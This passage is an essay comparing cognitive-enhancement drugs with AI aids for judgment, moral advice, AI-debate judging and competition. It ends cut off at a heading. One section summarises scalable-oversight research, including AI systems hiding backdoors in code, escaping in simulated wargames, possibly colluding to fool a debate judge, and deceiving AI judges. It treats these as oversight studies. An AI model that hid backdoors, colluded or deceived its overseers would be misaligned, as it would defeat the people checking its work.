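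The philosopher Robert Sparrow objected that someone who reads Tolstoy may learn reasons to be less judgmental, while someone who takes a pill merely comes to have different feelings. In response, Gordon and colleagues imagine a person who reads Tolstoy while taking a pill that makes the moral lessons easier to see. That person still has to read the book and think about it.

Gordon and colleagues also discuss a trial in which smokers took psilocybin, a psychedelic drug, as part of therapy to help them quit. Participants said in interviews that they had gained insight into why they smoked, and one said she had realised that being a "smoker" was not part of who she was. These are anecdotes from one study. Other reports describe people who kept their authoritarian views after taking psychedelics, or became radicalised. Gordon and colleagues treat this variety as support for their position, since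 the effect depends partly on what each person brings to the experience. But a drug that made people kinder or crueller at random would also have varied effects, and it would give them no more say in the outcome than a drug whose effect was fixed in advance.

Some aids are hard to classify. Suppose a man with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder takes methylphenidate and becomes less prone to violent outbursts. The drug has directly reduced his anger, which sounds determinative, but it has also given him the chance to reason before he acts, which sounds facilitative. Gordon and colleagues say he deserves little credit for becoming calmer, apart from his decision to seek help, but can take full credit for what he does with his new ability to reflect.

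Another difficulty is that a facilitative aid may work so well that the user sees the right reasons without any effort. Gordon and colleagues reply that praise may depend on a commitment to a worthwhile goal that requires sacrifice, not on effort. In their example, taken from Jean-Paul Sartre, someone must choose between joining the French Resistance and staying at home to look after their mother. That person might decide in an instant yet deserve praise, because either choice means giving up something important. This reply works for moral choices that involve sacrifice, but it gives little reason to praise an overseer who picks the correct answer with an aid and gives up nothing by doing so.

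Gordon (2024) suggests a more useful way to assign credit. She imagines a heart surgeon whose glasses display the patient's vital signs and medical history, making it much easier to see that the patient is at risk of a complication. An amateur wearing the same glasses would not see the risk, so the surgeon's expertise still mainly explains her success. Similarly, a mathematician might have failed to find a proof without a good breakfast, but we don't credit the breakfast, because it would not have led anyone without her ability to the proof. Gordon contrasts the surgeon with someone who has handed the thinking over entirely to a brain implant that supplies medical information on command and makes medical skill unnecessary.

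We can apply the same test to AI aids by asking how well an unskilled person would do with them. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, a participant who simply accepted a correct answer from the AI deserves little credit, since anyone could have done the same. But success was largely the participant's own when it came from catching the same chatbot in a contradiction. Whether an AI aid is facilitative or determinative therefore depends on how a person uses it as well as how it works.

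### When an aid supplies the reasons

A drug may change how well someone thinks, but it does not supply their ideas. A student who takes methylphenidate to write an essay may concentrate for longer and remember more, but the ideas still come from her own reading and reflection. If she uses a chatbot, it can provide the thesis, the evidence and the replies to objections ready-made.

The worry about ownership is stronger for AI aids than for drugs. If a student writes an essay with the help of a drug, it is hard to say which part belongs to someone or something other than her, and it would be absurd to credit the pharmacist, who knows nothing about the subject. With a chatbot, we can often point to the sentence or argument that the student did not think of. If she adopts the conclusion without following the argument, she will be unable to defend it against an objection that the chatbot did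 not mention.

A belief can be a person's own even if they got it from someone else. Most of what we know comes from teachers, books and other people. Hardly anyone has worked out for themselves that the Earth goes round the Sun, but the belief is still their own. A judgment differs from a fact we have looked up, because the person making it is supposed to have weighed the considerations for and against. They can still do that weighing when all the considerations came from other sources.

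The worry about passivity, however, is sometimes weaker for AI aids than for drugs. Kass contrasted drugs with teaching because a learner can understand what a teacher says and does. A user can also understand an AI critic's argument. Paul can ask the critic what it means, look up the study it cites and decide that the critic is wrong, none of which he can do with a stimulant. By Kass's standard, then, using the critic is more like being taught than like taking a drug.

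This is true only of aids that give reasons. If an adviser just displays "reject" in red letters, Paul has no reasons to understand. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) describes a more troubling kind of influence, in which an AI learns from a person's past behaviour and keeps rearranging their options so that the one it has selected looks most attractive. The person can still choose another option but may not notice the influence, and the system never has to give a reason. Steering people this way bypasses their reasoning, much as critics say drugs do.

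### An adviser and a Socratic assistant

Two proposals for AI that would improve people's moral decisions divide the work between the person and the AI very differently. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) observe that people often fall short of their own standards. Someone who cares about the environment, for example, may throw a cup in the wrong bin because she doesn't know what it is made of or where the waste goes. The adviser they propose would gather the relevant facts, apply the user's own values to them and recommend what to do.

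The proposal adapts an idea of the philosopher Roderick Firth, who defined moral judgments by the reactions of an imaginary ideal observer. Firth's observer knows all the non-moral facts, can picture them at once, and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. Giubilini and Savulescu would add the individual user's values, so the adviser's recommendations would take the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". The adviser could learn those principles by asking what the user thinks about various situations, or the user could choose a ready-made version, such as a Catholic or utilitarian one. Experts would set some limits, for example by preventing it from giving advice about killing or stealing.

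Giubilini and Savulescu argue that the adviser would increase people's autonomy by helping them act on their own values. They also expect it to make people think. A user who had asked for utilitarian advice might learn that she ought to give away half her income, and could then decide to give a third or conclude that she wasn't a utilitarian after all. They challenge bioconservatives to explain what would be wrong with an adviser that doesn't alter the user's brain and that she can ignore whenever she likes.

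Lara bases his answer on autonomy. He argues that once users have entered their values, they only have to accept or reject the adviser's recommendation. They don't need to understand how it follows from those values, so they are unlikely to become better at moral reasoning. He notes that Savulescu and Maslen accepted that their own, similar adviser might encourage deference more than deep reflection. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, a paper on personalised language models, adds that people's values often change and that people may be unable to state them. An adviser could therefore follow a user's stated values and still give advice that does not reflect what she cares about.

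Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant for moral questions. The user suggests an answer first. The assistant then asks about the facts behind it, the meaning of its terms and the logic of the argument, and explains what the main ethical theories imply. The user has the "first and last word". Lara expects that people would learn, with practice, to reason well without the assistant.

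Suppose a nurse is deciding whether to report a colleague's mistake. She has told the artificial moral adviser that she values both loyalty and patient safety, and safety somewhat more. The adviser recommends reporting. But she gave that ranking in general terms, before she knew that the mistake was minor and that her colleague had already corrected it. The moral question is how much loyalty should count in these circumstances, and the adviser has answered it for her. The Socratic assistant would make her answer it herself. In the cup example, the person has already settled the moral question and only needs the facts, so Socratic questioning would waste her time.

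The Socratic assistant's questions may be tiring and unpleasant, and Lara admits that it will appeal mainly to people who already think an examined life is worth the trouble. It may also be less neutral than he hopes. If it asks the nurse what the patient's family would want but never asks what her colleague stands to lose, it can push her toward reporting without recommending anything. Lara observes that in some of Plato's dialogues, Socrates claims to know nothing while relying on a particular doctrine.

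*AI Moral Enhancement* criticises such proposals in general for overlooking that people now improve morally largely by talking to one another. This is a reason to compare an AI aid with a conversation between colleagues as well as with solitary thought. The nurse might learn more from someone who has faced the same decision and lived with the result than from an AI.

These assistants now exist. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes one that uses several language models, and an ordinary chatbot can now play either role, depending on what the user asks for. A user who wants to avoid the effort of a Socratic conversation can just type "tell me what to do".

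People may often be tempted to follow an AI's advice because it seems good. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) asked 187 people, including business students, scholars and clergy, to assess advice on dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column. Some of the advice came from the columnist and some from GPT-4. The participants rated both as about equally useful, and 57% preferred the AI's advice when they had to choose. These results don't show that the AI's advice was right.

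Some evidence also suggests that people do not simply obey. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, nobody who received advice from a robot reported following it blindly. Those who agreed with the robot gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. But these reports are weak evidence of what influenced them, because people who have accepted a recommendation can usually think of a reason for it afterwards.

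### Which judgments can a person hand over?

Erler and Müller accept that Theodore can leave his investments to an adviser, but they object to handing over serious moral choices in the same way. Their view is the same whether the adviser is human or artificial.

Theodore's investments are important too, since his retirement depends on them. But he can hand them over to an adviser because he has already decided that he wants a good return at an acceptable risk, and the adviser only has to find a way to get it. With a serious moral choice, working out what matters most is usually part of the decision. Other people may also ask him to justify his choice. If Theodore moved his mother into a care home against her wishes, she could reasonably expect a better explanation than that an AI had recommended it.

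Many choices involve both kinds of question. Theodore might decide for himself that he wants to help children in poor countries, then let an AI find the charity that saves the most lives per pound. But if the AI's answer depended on whether to prefer saving lives now or educating children who will benefit later, he would have to make that choice himself. A good adviser would tell him when this happened instead of choosing for him.

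Erler and Müller also consider the reply that if Theodore always carries an adviser and trusts it, the adviser might count as part of his extended mind, and its reasoning would then be his. Even if that disputed theory is true, his mother would still want an explanation he understood.

### A judge in an AI debate

Suppose Paul now has to judge an AI debate about whether a research paper by an AI agent is sound. The debaters find the evidence, choose the examples and raise the objections, and Paul may contribute no argument. He reads the transcript and decides that the paper is unsound.

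The objection about the self is weak here, because the debate has changed what Paul believes about one paper, as a book review might. Gordon's conditions are still worth checking, particularly whether Paul would have decided otherwise if the other debater had made the better case. Judges seem to respond somewhat to the quality of the arguments, since those who changed their minds in Carro and colleagues' debates moved to the right answer more than twice as often as to the wrong one.

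Debate is less open to the objection about achievement than an adviser that hands over a verdict. The debaters disagree, so Paul can't just accept what he is told. He has to compare their arguments, and a person who couldn't follow them would be left guessing. Debate is therefore facilitative in its design. But the debaters did the research, so Paul, like a juror, can claim credit for weighing the evidence well but not for finding it.

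If Paul's company only wants to know whether the paper is sound, none of this matters. A correct verdict protects the people who rely on the paper, whoever deserves the praise. Gordon (2024) makes a similar distinction about her surgeon, whose skill may deserve praise but whose patient benefits from effective treatment whether or not it does. The cheapened achievement argument is about what an accomplishment is worth to the person who achieves it, and a company doesn't employ overseers to provide them with accomplishments.

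The company might then ask why it needs Paul. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, an AI judge without special instructions was right about as often as the human judges. If Paul doesn't make the verdict more accurate, there must be another reason to have him decide.

### When the verdict has to be the judge's own

One possible reason, which doesn't depend on whether the overseers deserve praise, is that the company wants a second, independent opinion. Suppose three overseers vote on each paper, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority will be right about 78% of the time. If all three instead always follow an AI adviser that is right 75% of the time, each becomes more accurate, but the group becomes less accurate than when they used their own judgment. They now make the same mistakes, so the majority is right only 75% of the time.

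Another reason is that some verdicts are supposed to express what people value. Developers collect human feedback on some questions that have no factual answer. Suppose a developer asks people whether an assistant should tell a user that their business plan is hopeless when the user only asked for help with spelling. Of 1,000 people who answer alone, 500 say yes. After an AI adviser argues for yes, 700 of another 1,000 do. If the developer trains its next model on the second result, it may be teaching the model a preference that came largely from the adviser while believing it came from the public.

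The answers people give alone aren't necessarily better. They may not have thought about the user who is about to invest their savings, and the adviser may have helped them see what they care about. The developer could learn more by having the adviser argue for no to a third group. If only 300 of them say yes, people are mostly following whatever the adviser says. If about 650 still say yes, the adviser has probably pointed out considerations that people find convincing for themselves.

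A third reason is responsibility. When a company requires a human to approve an AI system's work, it may want someone who can explain the decision and answer for it. Paul can do this if he understood the debate and can say why one side's argument was better. If he chose the debater who sounded more confident, the company learns very little from his signature.

Those who think that a person judging an AI debate owns the verdict can point to juries. Lawyers supply nearly all the arguments that a jury hears, and they are paid to be persuasive, yet we regard the verdict as the jury's. We require jurors to listen to both sides, be able to decide either way and make up their own minds. A person judging an AI debate can do all of that. If we demanded that people use only arguments they had thought of themselves, hardly any judgment would count as anyone's own, and most judgments would be worse.

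A critic can reply that a juror's independence depends partly on where the arguments come from. Opposing lawyers have different clients, training and experience, so one of them is likely to mention what the other has missed. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the same AI model played both debaters. If that model tends to overlook a kind of consideration, neither side will raise it, and the judge will choose freely between two incomplete cases. Developers can eventually detect this problem on factual questions by comparing verdicts with the truth, but a question of value may have no correct answer to compare them with, and the judge will feel that the decision was entirely her own.

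This reply seems right about questions of value, but it is an objection to relying on a single source, and people can reduce that reliance. Paul's company could use debaters built on different models, let overseers raise points that neither debater has mentioned, and record what each overseer thinks before the debate begins. It could also ask overseers afterwards to explain their reasons in their own words. Someone who can explain why the losing side was wrong, including on a point that the winning side never addressed, has a good claim to call the verdict their own.

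## If everyone has the aid, does anyone gain?

If an AI aid only helps people beat their rivals, they gain nothing once those rivals get the same aid, even if it leaves their skills intact and their judgments their own. Critics of enhancement made this argument, the argument from positional goods, about drugs.

### Positional goods

The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He never defined it clearly, but Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs his meaning from examples such as Old Master paintings, leadership jobs and undiscovered tourist destinations. For Hirsch, positional goods are scarce goods whose supply can barely be increased, if at all, without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. Economic growth therefore can't give everyone a quiet beach, even if it gives everyone a washing machine.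 People compete for positional goods by trying to have more of something else than their rivals, usually money or qualifications, and much of this effort is wasted. For example, when more people stay in education to compete for the same jobs, they all have to study longer to have the same chance.

The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift use the term differently. In a 2006 paper, which Brighouse had summarised in *More on Positional Goods* (2004), they define positional goods as goods whose absolute value to their owners depends on how much of the good they have compared with others. Their main examples are education, legal representation and the means of political influence. A degree is less help in getting a job when every other applicant has one. They note that a good can have both positional and non-positional value.

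Attractive jobs are positional in Fred Hirsch's sense because their number is limited, and this makes education positional in Brighouse and Swift's sense. Tyssedal imagines ten people and three attractive jobs, which go to the three people with the most education. Giving all ten more education would not create a fourth attractive job, and neither would giving them all an AI interview coach.

Tyssedal uses this example against Brighouse and Swift's claim that taking some of a positional good from those with the most makes the others better off in some respect. If the top three lose some education but keep their ranks, they still get the jobs. If all ten end up with the same education, employers need another way to choose, and they may choose the same people. Tyssedal is right that the number of jobs stays the same, but the example assumes that the top-ranked candidates always win. In many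 interviews and lawsuits, an advantage only makes winning more likely, so shrinking it gives the weaker side a better chance.

### A contest between two candidates

Suppose Maya and Tom are equally good candidates for a prize worth 100 to each of them. Each has a 50% chance of winning. An AI aid costs 10 in money and effort, and raises a candidate's chance to 70% if the other doesn't use it. If both use it, their chances return to 50%. The table shows each candidate's average gain after subtracting the cost of the aid.

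| | Tom does without the aid | Tom uses the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Maya does without the aid | Maya 50, Tom 50 | Maya 30, Tom 60 |
| Maya uses the aid | Maya 60, Tom 30 | Maya 40, Tom 40 |

Maya does better with the aid whether Tom goes without it (60 against 50) or uses it (40 against 30). The same is true for Tom, so they both use it and end up with 40 each, when they would each have had 50 if neither had. Neither gains by giving it up alone, because whoever did so would fall to 30.

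Whether the candidates end up worse off depends on the aid's price. Nobody would pay more than 20 for it, because it adds 20 to the expected winnings of whoever takes it up. If it were free, both candidates would be back at 50, as well off as before. Many AI aids cost little, but people can still end up worse off through the hours they spend using them and any skill they lose as a result.

So the fact that people choose an aid doesn't show that it benefits them. Prince (2026) raises a related doubt about genetic enhancement in *Cognitive gene enhancements and the capitalist meritocracy*, arguing that people want higher intelligence largely because their societies hand out jobs and status on the basis of it, using racist and patriarchal standards, so their wish for enhancement is not authentic. But the problem would remain in a society without those standards, because Maya and Tom may know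 exactly what they want and still end up in a race that both would have preferred to avoid.

Together, the two candidates lose 20. The outcome is still good overall if their use of the aid benefits other people by more than 20. That could easily happen if the prize is a research grant and the aid leads to better research, but it probably won't if the aid only polishes the wording of the proposals.

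### Cheating and fairness

If Tom doesn't know about the aid, or obeys a rule against it, Maya's advantage looks unfair. In *Enhancement and Cheating*, Roache (2008) considers this complaint about students who take modafinil or Ritalin and so improve their chances of getting the top qualifications and jobs. She replies that students have never competed on equal terms. Some are naturally cleverer or more disciplined, some have private tutors, and some rely on coffee or study software. Schools allow all of this, so anyone who wants a ban has to explain why the drugs are different.

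Roache accepts that society should discourage the pursuit of purely positional goods, and quotes Fred Hirsch's remark that "if everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better". But she points out that studying also helps people understand the world. If education were valuable only as a competition, qualifications would be purely positional too, and the argument for banning enhancement drugs would also justify banning exams.

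Exam results help patients by keeping incompetent people out of medicine, even if every student cares only about beating the others. We can therefore object to an aid that makes results less informative without objecting to exams. A drug with a small effect on memory hardly changes what an employer can learn from a grade, but a chatbot that writes the whole essay can make the grade useless as a sign of what the student can do.

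Schermer (2008), in *On the argument that enhancement is "cheating"*, argues that if cheating means breaking rules to gain an unfair advantage, an institution can deal with it by changing or enforcing the rules. Cheating is therefore no objection to enhancement as such. Schermer thinks it matters more whether a technology supports or undermines the goods that belong to a practice, which in education presumably include understanding a subject.

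If the rules allow the aid, the contest between Maya and Tom becomes fair but stays just as wasteful, because both use it and both end up with 40. An effective ban would restore the 50 they each started with. Each candidate gains 10 by using the aid whatever the other does, so to deter them the expected penalty has to be more than 10, such as a one-in-five chance of losing more than 50. Examiners can probably manage this in a supervised hall, but it is much harder with essays that students write at home. If nobody enforces the ban, an honest candidate gets 30 and a cheat gets 60.

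### What other people gain

*Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, by Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues, discusses the philosopher Allen Buchanan's complaint that the debate had focused on benefits to the people enhanced. Many writers assumed that one person's gain would be another's loss, as when two people apply for the same job. Buchanan replied that enhancements could also make people more productive, which would benefit everyone. Education already has both effects. When a qualification wins one applicant a job, another applicant loses out, but educated workers also make their colleagues more productive and invent medicines that strangers use.

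Jefferson and colleagues add that enhancement could make people better citizens, for example by making them more open-minded and more willing to reason with those they disagree with. They recognise that unequal access could also create an elite that uses its political skill for its own benefit. An AI aid that explains a tax proposal could likewise help a voter understand who would pay, but it could also help a lobbyist draft a loophole.

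In some work, the wider benefit clearly matters more than fairness between competitors. Roache observes that a lapse of concentration by a pilot or surgeon could be disastrous, and that keeping competition fair would not justify slowing the search for a cancer cure. The mathematician Paul Erdős proved many of his theorems while taking amphetamines, which does not make the theorems less important.

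Anomaly and Jones (2020), in *Cognitive Enhancement and Network Effects*, argue that intelligence has network effects, meaning that each additional person who has the trait tends to make others in the population better off. They conclude that parents should consider genetic means of raising intelligence in their children. Part of their evidence comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or to cheat for a short-term gain. In all four experiments they cite, pairs with higher average IQ scores cooperated more, although the result was statistically significant in only three. In the most recent experiment, the researchers secretly matched students with others who had similar scores, and the high-scoring pairs were exceptionally likely to cooperate in every round.

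Maya and Tom also face a prisoner's dilemma, but only once, so greater intelligence would not give either of them a selfish reason to hold back. Two research groups that competed for the same grant every year might learn to hold back.

Anomaly and Jones also argue that better-informed voters improve the government everyone lives under, and that countries with higher average test scores have better economic institutions. This evidence is weaker. Good institutions also pay for schools and health care, which raise test scores, so the causation may run the other way. Anomaly and Jones also treat support for market-oriented policies as a sign of good judgment, which many voters would dispute. None of the evidence comes from people who became more intelligent through an enhancement or started using an AI aid. They accept that genetic enhancement might become positional, with falling returns and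 rising costs, though they expect real gains up to some threshold.

### One aid, three settings

Goodman (2010) argues in *Cognitive Enhancement, Cheating, and Accomplishment* that we should distinguish between the activities people want to enhance instead of judging enhancement as a whole. The same is true of AI aids, such as a program that finds the strongest objections to an argument and the evidence that bears on it.

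An applicant could use the program to improve her essay for a university with a fixed number of places. If every applicant does this, the essays improve but the university admits no more people. It may also find the essays harder to tell apart and rely more on interviews, for which applicants would then buy other aids. The applicants still gain something if the program teaches them to argue better. But an aid can greatly improve people's work without teaching them anything extra, as happened with the Turkish pupils who practised mathematics with a chatbot. To the extent that applicants want the place and learn nothing, the program's benefit is positional.

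It is also positional for the two sides in a lawsuit, because every case has one winner and one loser whether or not they use it. If both sides use it, neither has an advantage over the other, and both have paid for it. The public may still gain or lose, depending on how the program affects the verdicts. Suppose the side in the right wins 70 cases out of 100 when nobody has the program. If the program mostly uncovers real evidence, that side might win 80 when both use it, because it usually has more real evidence to find. If the program mostly makes weak arguments sound convincing, that side might win only 60.

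Election campaigns are similar, but they have fewer safeguards against misleading arguments. A court hears both sides and can exclude unreliable evidence, but a campaign can use the program to find the argument most likely to sway each voter and send it to people who will never read the other side's reply.

For the judge in the lawsuit, the benefit of the same program is mostly not positional. If it helps her notice a gap in the evidence, that help is just as useful when the judge in the next courtroom uses the program too. Both gain, because they aren't competing to be right. A voter who uses the program to check a claim about hospital waiting times also benefits when other voters check it, because she has to live under the government they elect.

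There are exceptions even among people who want the truth. An investor who learns that a company is in trouble can profit only before other investors find out. A judge may want to be known as the best in her court. And a judge's accuracy depends partly on how good the lawyers are at misleading her, so her aid may have to improve as the lawyers' aids do.

### The enhanced rat race

Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, argues that even people who want an enhancement for its own sake, such as for the pleasure of understanding more, have reason to fear this kind of competition. He is discussing enhancements that nobody can update, such as changes to an embryo's genes and perhaps some brain implants, and he assumes that the technology improves about as fast as consumer electronics. A person's enhancement would then look clumsy within five years, and people only slightly younger would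 have much greater abilities.

Sparrow estimates that people now spend perhaps 20 to 30 years at their peak relative to others. In what he calls an "enhanced rat race", that peak would shrink to two or three years in their early twenties, and they would have to work furiously to make the most of it. They would then spend decades losing jobs and influence to younger rivals, envying them, and wishing they or their parents had waited for a better version of the enhancement. This would happen even to people who had never wanted to outdo anyone.

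At any given time, it would still be rational for people to enhance themselves or their children, since those who didn't would fall even further behind. But it might also be rational to prefer that nobody could, as it was for Maya and Tom. Sparrow concludes that a society might reasonably ban enhancements that people can't update. He accepts that older people might benefit from living among more capable young ones, but suspects that people with different generations of enhancement would find it hard to work together, and that older people's distress at being left behind could outweigh their material gains.

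Most AI aids can be updated, so this argument doesn't apply to them. A company can update its software for everyone at once, so a sixty-year-old can use the same model as a twenty-year-old on the day it comes out. Sparrow himself says that updating solves the problem wherever it is possible, and that external devices could presumably do much of what implants do, though less efficiently.

Part of his worry still applies. He imagines someone who never learns to read because a brain implant gives them direct access to the internet. When the manufacturer goes out of business and the implant stops working, that person is worse off than if they had never had it. A programmer who had always relied on an AI to find faults in code could be in a similar position if her employer cancelled the subscription.

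### Who gets the strongest models?

Sparrow also doubts that publicly funded enhancement would keep people equal, because the state would have to pay for new versions every few years. In consumer electronics, the price of a given feature usually falls while the price of the latest technology stays about the same. If AI aids follow this pattern, cheap models will help people with tasks of fixed difficulty. Last year's model may be good enough to check a claim about waiting times. But someone in a lawsuit needs an aid as good as the other side's, so a cheaper version of last year's model won't help much if the other side has this year's.

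In *Cognitive Enhancement and the Threat of Inequality*, Veit (2018) gives three replies to people who would ban cognitive enhancement because it might increase inequality. He sees no evidence that it would, and thinks it might reduce inequality, since modafinil seems to help weaker performers more. Even if inequality did grow, he argues, one enhanced scientist who found a cure could do enough good to outweigh the harm. And a ban might make matters worse by creating a black market that only the rich could afford. He prefers subsidies, and expects that if an enhancement raised people's earnings, banks would lend them money for it and employers would often pay.

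Loans are less reassuring when the benefit is positional. If Maya already has the aid and Tom borrows 10 to buy it, his chance of winning rises from 30% back to 50%, where it was before either of them had the aid, and he now owes 10. A subsidy would spare him the debt and make the contest fair, but someone would still pay for two aids that cancel each other out. Subsidies make more sense for people trying to find the truth, because each additional user gains without taking anything from anyone else.

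There is some evidence that when everyone has the same AI aid, weaker users gain more from it. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while using AI, but the experienced ones did not. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people more if they had been less confident in their first answer.

But aids could also widen gaps, because some people use them better than others. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes experiments in which AI models judged answers with the help of an AI critic. The critic helped only when the judge treated its objections as claims to verify, rather than as testimony to summarise. If the same is true of people, those who already tend to check claims will gain the most.

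None of these experiments shows what happens when the strongest users also have the strongest aids. The same aid can make people more equal or less equal, depending on who gets it. Suppose one reviewer catches 40 errors out of 100 and another catches 60, and an aid would help the weaker reviewer catch 20 more and the stronger one 5 more. The gap would shrink from 20 errors to 5 if both had the aid, but grow to 25 if only the stronger reviewer had it.

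### An overseer against a stronger system

An overseer is trying to find the truth, so an aid that makes Paul more accurate doesn't make other overseers less accurate. But the AI agent whose reports he checks keeps improving, unlike a hospital statistic. His success depends on how good he is relative to the agent, particularly if it is trying to hide something from him.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between the two and measure their skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the gap is the system's rating minus the overseer's, the overseer's chance of winning is:

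1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

With equal ratings, the overseer's chance is 50%. Suppose the system starts 200 points ahead and then gains another 200. The table shows the overseer's chance before and after that gain, depending on how much an aid helps.

| | Gap | Overseer's chance |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 | 24% |
| System gains 200, overseer gains nothing | 400 | 9% |
| System gains 200, overseer gains 100 | 300 | 15% |
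| System gains 200, overseer gains 200 | 200 | 24% |
| System gains 200, overseer gains 300 | 100 | 36% |

An overseer who gains 100 points is more skilled but less likely to succeed than before, with a 15% chance instead of 24%. The aid is still worth having, because without it the chance would be 9%. Even an aid that only let the overseer keep pace with the system would not be wasteful in the way Maya's and Tom's aids were. It makes little difference to most people which of two equally good candidates wins a prize, but anyone who relies on the reports needs the overseer to win.

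*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites earlier research which found that larger AI models produce work that is harder to criticise, but are also better critics. Whether overseers gain from better models therefore depends on which effect is larger, and Engels and colleagues found that this varies with the task.

They had AI models play both roles in four games. They then compared each model's skill in a role with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, which they used as a rough measure of general ability. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret enemy among them. In Debate, a judge tries to pick the right answer after hearing two debaters. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a harmful feature the system has hidden in a program. In Wargames, the overseer tries to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story.

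| Game | Which role benefited more from general ability? | Estimated success against a system 400 points stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | System | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseer | 9.4% |

In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better overseers but hardly any better at playing the system's side. This is encouraging, but the success rates are low. The figure for Debate looks much better than the others only because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

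The Backdoor Code results are less alarming than they seem. The stronger models did better mainly because more of their backdoors worked, not because the backdoors were harder to spot. It was not clear that even the strongest models would beat the weakest overseers more than half the time. But these backdoors were simpler than real ones, which may be spread across many files.

The percentages assume that developers use nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. Every step has to succeed. Suppose the final system is 400 points stronger than the first overseer, and that an overseer and a system of equal general ability are evenly matched at the task. Checking the final system directly would succeed 9% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each step would succeed 24% of the time, so both would succeed about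 6% of the time.

The result changes if the task favours the overseer, say by 400 points. A direct check would then succeed 50% of the time, while two smaller steps would each succeed 76% of the time, or about 58% overall. Engels and colleagues likewise found that extra steps help when the task favours the overseer and that a single step works best when it favours the system. Choosing or redesigning the task may therefore matter more than adding more layers of checking.

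These estimates come from simplified games between AI models that researchers had told to deceive, and no humans acted as overseers. In Debate, Engels and colleagues also assumed that the debaters would oppose each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to fool the judge.

Later experiments suggest that a gap in general ability does not determine whether an aid will help. Carro and colleagues thought their debaters had the largest advantage over human judges and small AI models. Debate made the human judges more accurate, but in most settings it gave the small models no comparable gain. More capable AI judges did not benefit reliably either. GPT-5.2 improved, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

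The aid's skill at telling good work from bad may be a better guide. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* covers five pairings of AI models. In each, the stronger model proposed and criticised answers, and the weaker one judged them. The tasks were programming problems and logic puzzles with answers that a computer could check. In three pairings, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers. In the other two, it made no significant difference. The critic helped where it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what it said. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a company could run the same test before giving its overseers an AI critic. The company might also save money by using a single critique, which helped about as much as a full exchange of arguments.

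Another approach is to make the overseer's task depend less on how capable the system is. *FormalJudge* (2026) tested how well AI judges detect deception by AI agents. The judges' accuracy fell substantially as the agents became more capable, and asking the judges to reason step by step did not consistently help. When the judge extracted only individual facts and a logic program checked whether those facts broke the rules, accuracy stayed above 90%, even when the agent was about ten times the size of the judge.

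This method works only where someone can state the rules precisely. It could help Paul find out whether an agent edited a file it was told to leave alone. A rule for judging whether a research paper's assumptions are reasonable is much harder to write, and Paul's chance of catching a mistake there still depends on whether his aids improve as fast as the agent does.

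## Can people who judge for others be obliged to use an aid?

If Paul's chance of catching a mistake depends on his aids, his employer may want to require him to use them. Most writers on enhancement asked whether people may take a drug for their own purposes. A few asked whether surgeons and pilots might be obliged to take one, because their mistakes can harm other people.

### The duty to enhance

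Santoni de Sio, Faulmüller and Vincent (2014), in *How cognitive enhancement can change our duties*, argue that professionals could have a duty to take a cognitive enhancement drug if it were reasonably safe and reduced the risk of serious mistakes. They limit this duty to circumstances, such as emergencies, where less invasive options like taking a nap or handing over to a rested colleague would not work as well. They do not make consent a condition, because they are asking what society may demand of professionals who would rather not take the drug.

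Santoni de Sio and colleagues expect judges to decide the question by analogy, so they look for precedents, such as antiseptics in surgery. When antiseptics were new, their benefits were unproven and their risks unknown, and nobody expected surgeons to clean their hands with carbolic acid. Once the practice was cheap, widely available and known to save lives, surgeons could no longer refuse. Santoni de Sio and colleagues admit that a drug acting on the brain is far more invasive than a hand wash. They use the example only to show that good practice can override a professional's preferences, as it does when doctors and lawyers give up evenings for compulsory courses.

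Santoni de Sio and colleagues find a closer precedent in drivers with epilepsy or diabetes, whom the law may require to take medicine that affects the brain. The legal justification is the danger to other road users, not the driver's own health. They infer that it makes little difference whether the medicine treats or enhances.

The inference is stronger for tired surgeons than for rested ones. An epileptic driver who hasn't taken medicine and a surgeon who has been awake all night both pose an added danger that a pill might remove. A rested surgeon does not, so requiring her to take a drug to exceed her usual standard needs a further argument. The evidence also favours limiting the duty to tired surgeons, because modafinil helps sleep-deprived people more than rested ones.

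In 2009, Queensland Health, an Australian health authority, suggested that surgeons could manage fatigue with up to 400 milligrams of caffeine, or five to six cups of coffee. It cited cost and availability, rather than any objection to drugs that act on the brain, as its reasons for preferring caffeine to modafinil.

On safety, Santoni de Sio and colleagues point out that doctors have prescribed methylphenidate to children for decades. That is weaker support for giving it to healthy surgeons, because a child with an attention disorder gets a benefit that can outweigh the side effects, while a surgeon would bear them for somebody else's benefit.

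### Why the law does not require the drug

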